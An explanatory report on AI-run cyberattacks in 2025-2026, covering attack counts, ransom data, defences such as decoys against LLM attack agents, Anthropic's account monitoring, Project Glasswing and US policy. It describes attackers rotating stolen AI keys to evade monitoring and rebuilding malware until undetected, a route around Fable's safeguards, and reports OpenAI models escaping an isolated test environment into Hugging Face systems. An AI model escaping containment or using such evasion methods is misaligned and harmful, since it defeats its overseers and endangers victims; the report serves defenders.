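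The interview has no date, but it took place after the February report. The other manager, Richard Emerson, mentioned agentic ransomware that had run an extortion operation from end to end. If he meant JadePuffer, which Sysdig reported on 1 July, the interview took place at most eight weeks before Unit 42's press briefing on 26 August. At the briefing, Sam Rubin told reporters that the company believed "this is a generational shift in cybersecurity" (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*).

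Rubin's evidence came from Unit 42's internal tests of frontier models and from attackers it had seen using commercial AI tools, most notably in the ten-hour breach, which Unit 42 was still investigating. In April, Unit 42 had estimated that attackers would have capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model within a year. Rubin thought this was starting to happen after less than five months.

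THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes NOVA, Unit 42's autonomous system for finding flaws in software. In two months, NOVA examined 3,915 open-source projects and confirmed 14,090 flaws. Almost none had been reported before, and Unit 42 rated about 5,600 of the flaws as high or critical. An attacker with a similar system would have many new ways to break in. However, the NCSC found in November that attackers using AI were still relying on weaknesses that defenders already knew about, so they were apparently not exploiting new ones.

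Tests of a model and one breach were thin support for a claim about the balance between all attackers and all defenders, because they show only what attackers could do with the model and that one company wasn't ready. Rubin's colleague Sherrod DeGrippo was more restrained at the same briefing, saying that fully agentic attacks were not far off but that for now attackers were using AI "piece by piece by piece".

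Rubin's warning also came a day after McBroom's survey, in which Unit 42 described AI malware as mostly harmless experiments. The two are compatible, since the survey counted files and Rubin was talking about agents, but a customer who read both might reasonably have wondered how worried to be. Unit 42 reported the Cairn campaign on 12 November, and later that month Dekel and Fakterman described further campaigns run by agents. Rubin's claim was therefore better supported in December than when he made it, though the additional support is still a list of cases.

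### What the counts miss

Investigators usually infer AI use from its traces, so they can miss it or report it where there was none. Suppose AI agents run 200 of the 1,000 attacks in a year. If investigators recognize the agent in a quarter of those 200, they correctly identify 50. If they also mistake 5% of the other 800 for the work of an agent, they add 40 more. They would then report 90 AI-run attacks, and nearly half of those reports would be wrong.

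If the only change the next year is that investigators have learned what to look for and recognize three quarters of the real cases, they will report 190. The published number will have more than doubled while the true number stayed at 200. A similar effect must account for part of the increase in reports during 2026, because security companies were looking much harder for agents by the autumn. If attackers learn to remove the traces, the published number would fall even if the true number stayed the same.

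Companies also see different parts of the problem.

| Evidence | What it covers | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's caseload | Serious incidents at organizations that hired it | The attackers' own machines |
| McBroom's malware survey | Files with a known link to AI | Agents that use ordinary tools |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group's February report | Mainly misuse of Gemini | Other companies' models |
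| Anthropic's 832 banned accounts | Misuse of Claude that Anthropic caught | Other models, and users it didn't catch |
| Logs collected by Biasini and his colleagues | Several companies' AI tools on attackers' machines | Attackers who cover their tracks |

These rows can't be added up to get a total. One criminal might use Gemini for research and Claude for code, then attack a client of Unit 42, and appear in three rows. Criminals who run an open-weight model on a rented server might not appear in any. The Cairn campaign suggests that such attackers are probably becoming more common, and AI companies can't count them.

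Google has much the same commercial interest as Palo Alto Networks in raising alarm about AI-run attacks. On the day it announced the threshold, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted a product called Google AI Threat Defense.

This interest probably affects the wording and the choice of cases more than the facts reported. Reassuring findings can also sell products. McBroom's statement that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample is good publicity, and outsiders can't check it.

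### What the attacks cost

Even less evidence exists on losses. Anthropic hasn't estimated the value of the data taken in the September 2025 attack, and the reports on the main attacks of 2026 don't establish how much money the victims lost. The closest available measure is Unit 42's record of ransoms in its 2025 cases, which doesn't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
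|---|---|---|
| Median first demand | $1.25 million | $1.5 million |
| Median payment, among victims who paid | $267,500 | $500,000 |
| Payment as a share of the victim's apparent annual revenue | 0.6% | 0.26% |

The median payment nearly doubled, but the last row suggests this is because the victims who paid in 2025 were much bigger companies, which can pay more, rather than because of AI. If a payment of $267,500 was 0.6% of revenue, the victim had revenue of about $45 million, while $500,000 at 0.26% implies about $190 million. These estimates are rough because dividing one median by another doesn't give the exact median revenue.

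Unit 42 thinks AI helps extortionists negotiate more consistently and handle more victims at once, but any such help has not clearly got them better terms. In cases that involved negotiation, the median reduction in the demand rose from 53% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Extortionists may have started with higher demands because they expected to lower them.

Ransoms are only part of the harm. About 41% of the victims could restore their systems from backups without paying, but many organizations that recovered still lost working time and had to rebuild systems. Espionage victims get no ransom demand, and may not know for years what the stolen information was worth to others.

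Criminals also steal access to AI services. In Unit 42's interview, Emerson described attackers who find a company's exposed credentials for these services and run up charges on its account that could reach millions of dollars. He gave no total for these losses. They are separate from the harm done by AI-run attacks, since a person can steal credentials without using AI.

Estimating how much harm AI adds requires knowing what would have happened without it. Suppose an extortionist would have attacked two companies in a year by hand, but attacks six with an AI agent. AI is responsible for four of the six losses, but an investigator at any one of the companies can't tell whether its loss is one of the four. The extra attacks would show only in the total number of victims. Unit 42's caseload doesn't measure that total, because it depends on how many victims hire Unit 42 and how many cases its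 staff can take on.

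## What can defenders, AI companies and governments do?

Organizations can prepare for AI-run attacks without a reliable count of them, because most defenses that stop an AI agent also stop a human attacker. The main difference is how much time defenders have. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes an intruder who started with one stolen developer token, a string of characters that works like a password, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

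### Prevention and automatic containment

Many companies have an analyst investigate each alarm and decide how to respond. Suppose an alarm goes off 30 minutes into an attack, and an analyst gets to it two hours later and investigates for an hour. The analyst can then act three and a half hours into the attack. That is early enough in the median intrusion of 2025, which took two days to reach data theft, but half an hour too late in the case Anthropic describes.

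With automatic containment, security software suspends an account or disconnects a computer as soon as it detects suspicious activity, without waiting for a person, who reviews the decision afterwards. The drawback is false alarms. If a company has 20,000 accounts and the software wrongly suspends one in 10,000 each day, two employees a day lose access for a while. If it wrongly suspended one in 200, 100 employees a day would lose access, and the company would soon turn the software off. A company can limit the disruption by automatically blocking only the riskiest actions, such as creating an administrator account.

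Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told reporters in August 2026 that existing defences "weren't necessarily built for or prepared for these machine-speed attacks", according to Kapko. His employer sells newer defences, and the evidence that they work is fairly thin. Woodward and Rogoyski cite security monitoring companies that say AI has cut their investigations from hours to minutes. They also cite an IBM study in which organizations that used AI and automation extensively saved more than $2 million per breach on average. Those organizations probably had bigger security budgets, so AI may not explain the whole saving. In experiments by Balassone and colleagues, an AI defender kept attackers out of a simulated military network but failed every time on the enterprise network.

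The Cairn attackers and JadePuffer both relied on weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. Fixing these weaknesses before an attack forces an agent to try something harder, however fast it works. This is old advice, but many organizations still don't follow it, often because they can't update old systems without breaking them.

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers use them. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about it, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

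Recognizing known malicious programs is becoming less useful. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents test its malware against security products, then modify and rebuild it until it went undetected. Rules that detect behaviour, such as a program reading the passwords stored in a browser, should stay useful for longer, because a rebuilt password stealer still has to read those passwords.

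### Stolen passwords and keys

Kapko reported that Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42 considers identity, meaning credentials and the accounts they open, the main way in for attackers. Anthropic likewise found that most intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, began with stolen credentials. One suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left in the code.

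Organizations can require a second proof of identity at login, make tokens expire quickly, and search their own code for keys that attackers could find. They can also limit which systems each account can reach. This limit matters most once an AI agent is inside the network, because it will try each credential on one system after another, as Claude did in the September 2025 attack.

None of these controls stops every attack. A token shows that its owner has already logged in, so a thief who steals one may never need the second proof. The Russian group tricked people into approving its access through their email provider's genuine login process. ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials inside victims' systems so they could still get in after the victims changed the stolen ones. A company can also lose data through another company's mistakes. One affiliate broke into a software provider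 and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, whose own passwords may have been secure.

### Decoys for AI agents

A decoy is a fake target, such as a login page that leads nowhere or a password that opens nothing. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Decoys are well suited to catching AI agents because agents tend to treat what they read on a target's systems as true.

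*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, November 2026) described a detailed test of decoys combined with an isolated copy of the application under attack. Before the attack, one AI agent read the application's source code and listed up to ten places where an attack seemed likely. Another agent planned fake pages and planted false passwords and keys.

During the attack, ordinary software called a router monitored each visitor. If a visitor opened a decoy, used a false key or sent attack code to one of the listed places, the router sent that request and all the visitor's later ones to the copy, which had its own storage and a fake secret.

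The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an agent framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers gave the attackers web applications with real, published flaws without telling them what the flaws were, and told them to be sceptical of anything that looked too easy.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Planned decoys | Decoys, extra router rules and a live AI responder |
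|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

*Number of tasks in which the attacker compromised the real application.*

The zero success rates are uncertain. Roh and colleagues kept only one run per task, and only 31 of ARTEX's 40 runs against the planned decoys in the second experiment were valid. Across both ARTEX experiments, 30 of the tasks that ARTEX had won without a defence had a valid run with planned decoys. ARTEX's true success rate on those tasks could be as high as 11.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The live responder and extra rules made no statistically significant difference.

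The decoys mostly redirected working attacks. Against the planned decoys, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new tasks. The real application was therefore safe only because the router detected ARTEX in time, typically after five or six requests and within 30 seconds.

The planning agent listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for the 40-task experiment. In six of the cases the planning agent missed, ARTEX had broken in when there was no defence, but with the decoys in place it was detected because it probed elsewhere. An attacker who knew the flaw and went straight to it might have got through.

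The decoys also misled ARTEX's operator. In 30 of 110 valid runs, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine, and in 20 of those it had found no way to break in. Such reports give the operator more to check. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so this benefit to defenders may depend heavily on the attacker's model and framework.

Planning cost only about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application, but the experiment was easier than a real attack would be, because the router could always identify the attacker's requests. A real attacker could change addresses and start again as a new visitor. Roh and colleagues didn't compare their system with blocking the same visitors, which might work just as well. Their only test on harmless traffic used a program that followed links, and the router never classified it as an attacker. A real customer wrongly classified as an attacker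 would stay on the copy and might place orders that never arrived.

Other decoy systems have had mixed results. Roh and colleagues cite one called AgentTrap, which left the real weakness reachable and lowered the attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

### Monitoring and banning accounts

An AI company can sometimes see an attack before the victim does. When Anthropic finds one, it bans the accounts, shares what it learned with authorities and other companies, and improves its detection. Sharing is important because a banned attacker can move to a competitor's model. After studying the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic updated the classifiers that look for the highest-risk attackers. Nobody outside the company can tell how many attacks these measures prevent.

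Anthropic's cases show that monitoring can be slow. In spring 2026, a French-speaking political hacker used Claude against 42 organizations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The campaign ran for a month on API keys stolen from Claude customers. The hacker's software switched between keys, so the requests blended in with those of real customers. Closing an account with a stolen key also cuts off the customer, and the hacker can switch to another key.

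A ShinyHunters affiliate used another stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic therefore advises customers to guard their AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their main systems. Anthropic can't enforce that advice, and monitoring depends partly on customers following it.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it didn't plan to release Claude Mythos Preview generally and would give it to selected defenders. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks among the partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before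 attackers had a comparable model.

The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

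But people couldn't verify, report and repair the flaws at the same rate, which Anthropic called the new bottleneck. Attackers can exploit a flaw until it is repaired, and the repair itself can show them where the flaw was, which increases the danger to anyone who is slow to install it. Anthropic later set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits, partly to speed up repairs to open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

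Project Glasswing mainly prepares for future attacks, since the attackers documented in 2026 mostly didn't need unknown flaws. Finding an unknown flaw in OpenBSD, for example, would not have helped the teachers' union in the Cairn campaign.

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and it gave about 150 more organizations access to its own. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it announced Fable 5, a public version of the same class of model. Anthropic said that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards without finding a universal method. Even so, the release is somewhat at odds with what Anthropic had written about safeguards a week earlier.

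Limited access seems to have kept Mythos away from attackers. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes no cyberattack that used Mythos or Fable, though few people had access to Mythos and Fable had been public for only part of the period. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the attempts show that firms with access to restricted models become targets.

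AI companies also have to contain their own models, because vetting customers doesn't protect anyone from a model that escapes during testing. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got out and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, the public library of AI models.

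Selective access to AI models gives AI companies a lot of influence over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies' access programmes as a new centre of power in the industry. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, objects that the early members of Project Glasswing included no African government, operator or university. If comparable models spread without restrictions, attackers will be able to use them against African networks whose defenders had no early access.

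In October, Anthropic moved the members into a programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. The programme is easier to get into, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### Models on the attacker's own machine

Monitoring, filters and bans work only if the attacker's requests pass through the AI company's servers, so they don't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

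The developer can still test a model before publishing it and withhold it if it is too dangerous. This protects people only if every developer with a comparable model does the same. If an attacker rents servers to run a large model, the hosting company could close the account after a complaint, but somebody has to trace the attack to those servers first.

Closed models still have abilities that open ones lack. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on average for about 20 of the 41. Limiting access to the closed models therefore kept that ability from attackers. But it didn't stop attackers who only needed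 to guess a password, and only the victims' own defences could have done so.

### Congress and the June 2026 executive order

On 26 November 2025, the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security and two subcommittee chairmen asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the September attack. They were worried that a state group had carried out the attack with a commercial American product "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". The committee's *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025) lists Logan Graham as a witness, but not Amodei.

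According to the House Committee on Homeland Security transcript, Graham proposed at the hearing on 17 December that the government test models for abilities that affect national security, that AI companies and the government share more information about misuse, and that the industry get useful models to defenders. He also argued for keeping advanced chips from China. Representative Shri Thanedar called for a ten-year extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about threats, was due to expire the following month.

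The US government acted on similar ideas in 2026, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces that action to the announcement of Mythos in April rather than to the September attack. Anthropic briefed members of Congress on Mythos in closed meetings. One attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties were mostly concerned with keeping the American lead in computing power.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. The order encourages developers to give the government early access to their most capable models but expressly rules out a licensing requirement.

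The order also sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, gives state and local authorities more access to defensive AI tools, and tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins. It therefore covers versions of all three of Graham's proposals. Prosecution may deter criminals whom the police can reach, but it is unlikely to deter Chinese or Russian intelligence officers working from their own countries.

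The early-access arrangement is hard to judge because most of it is secret. The government can examine a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the threshold for which models count is classified. Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework even though the order doesn't classify it. The government has good reasons to hide a test that would tell attackers which abilities it fears most. But outsiders also can't see whether anything happens when a model does badly, and developers can decline to take part.

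### The case against restricting models

The government's other measure was much more forceful. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

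The government gave no specific reason in its letter. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration the company reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

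The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June, and Fable returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

The dispute shows why it is hard to restrict these models without hurting defenders. Attackers and defenders both ask models to find flaws, so a filter strict enough to stop an intruder will often stop a programmer too. Anthropic said many users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

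The directive also mainly harms people who follow the rules. Companies that had built Fable into their work lost access overnight, while attackers using open-weight models were unaffected. Woodward and Rogoyski add that defenders in allied countries now have to plan for the US government cutting them off again. They compare the directive with American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which the government had largely abandoned by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through academic papers and open-source software.

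Anthropic's objections were partly commercial, since it had sales to lose. It also accepts restrictions in principle, having itself withheld Mythos. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The strongest argument for restrictions is that even a few months' delay gives software companies time to fix flaws before attackers can find them with similar models.

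That argument is a much stronger case for giving vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, than for the June directive, which took the models away from defenders too. But early access goes mainly to large organizations with skilled staff. A small union or human rights group is unlikely to get Mythos or have anyone who could use it, so it benefits only if its software suppliers fix the flaws and it installs the updates.
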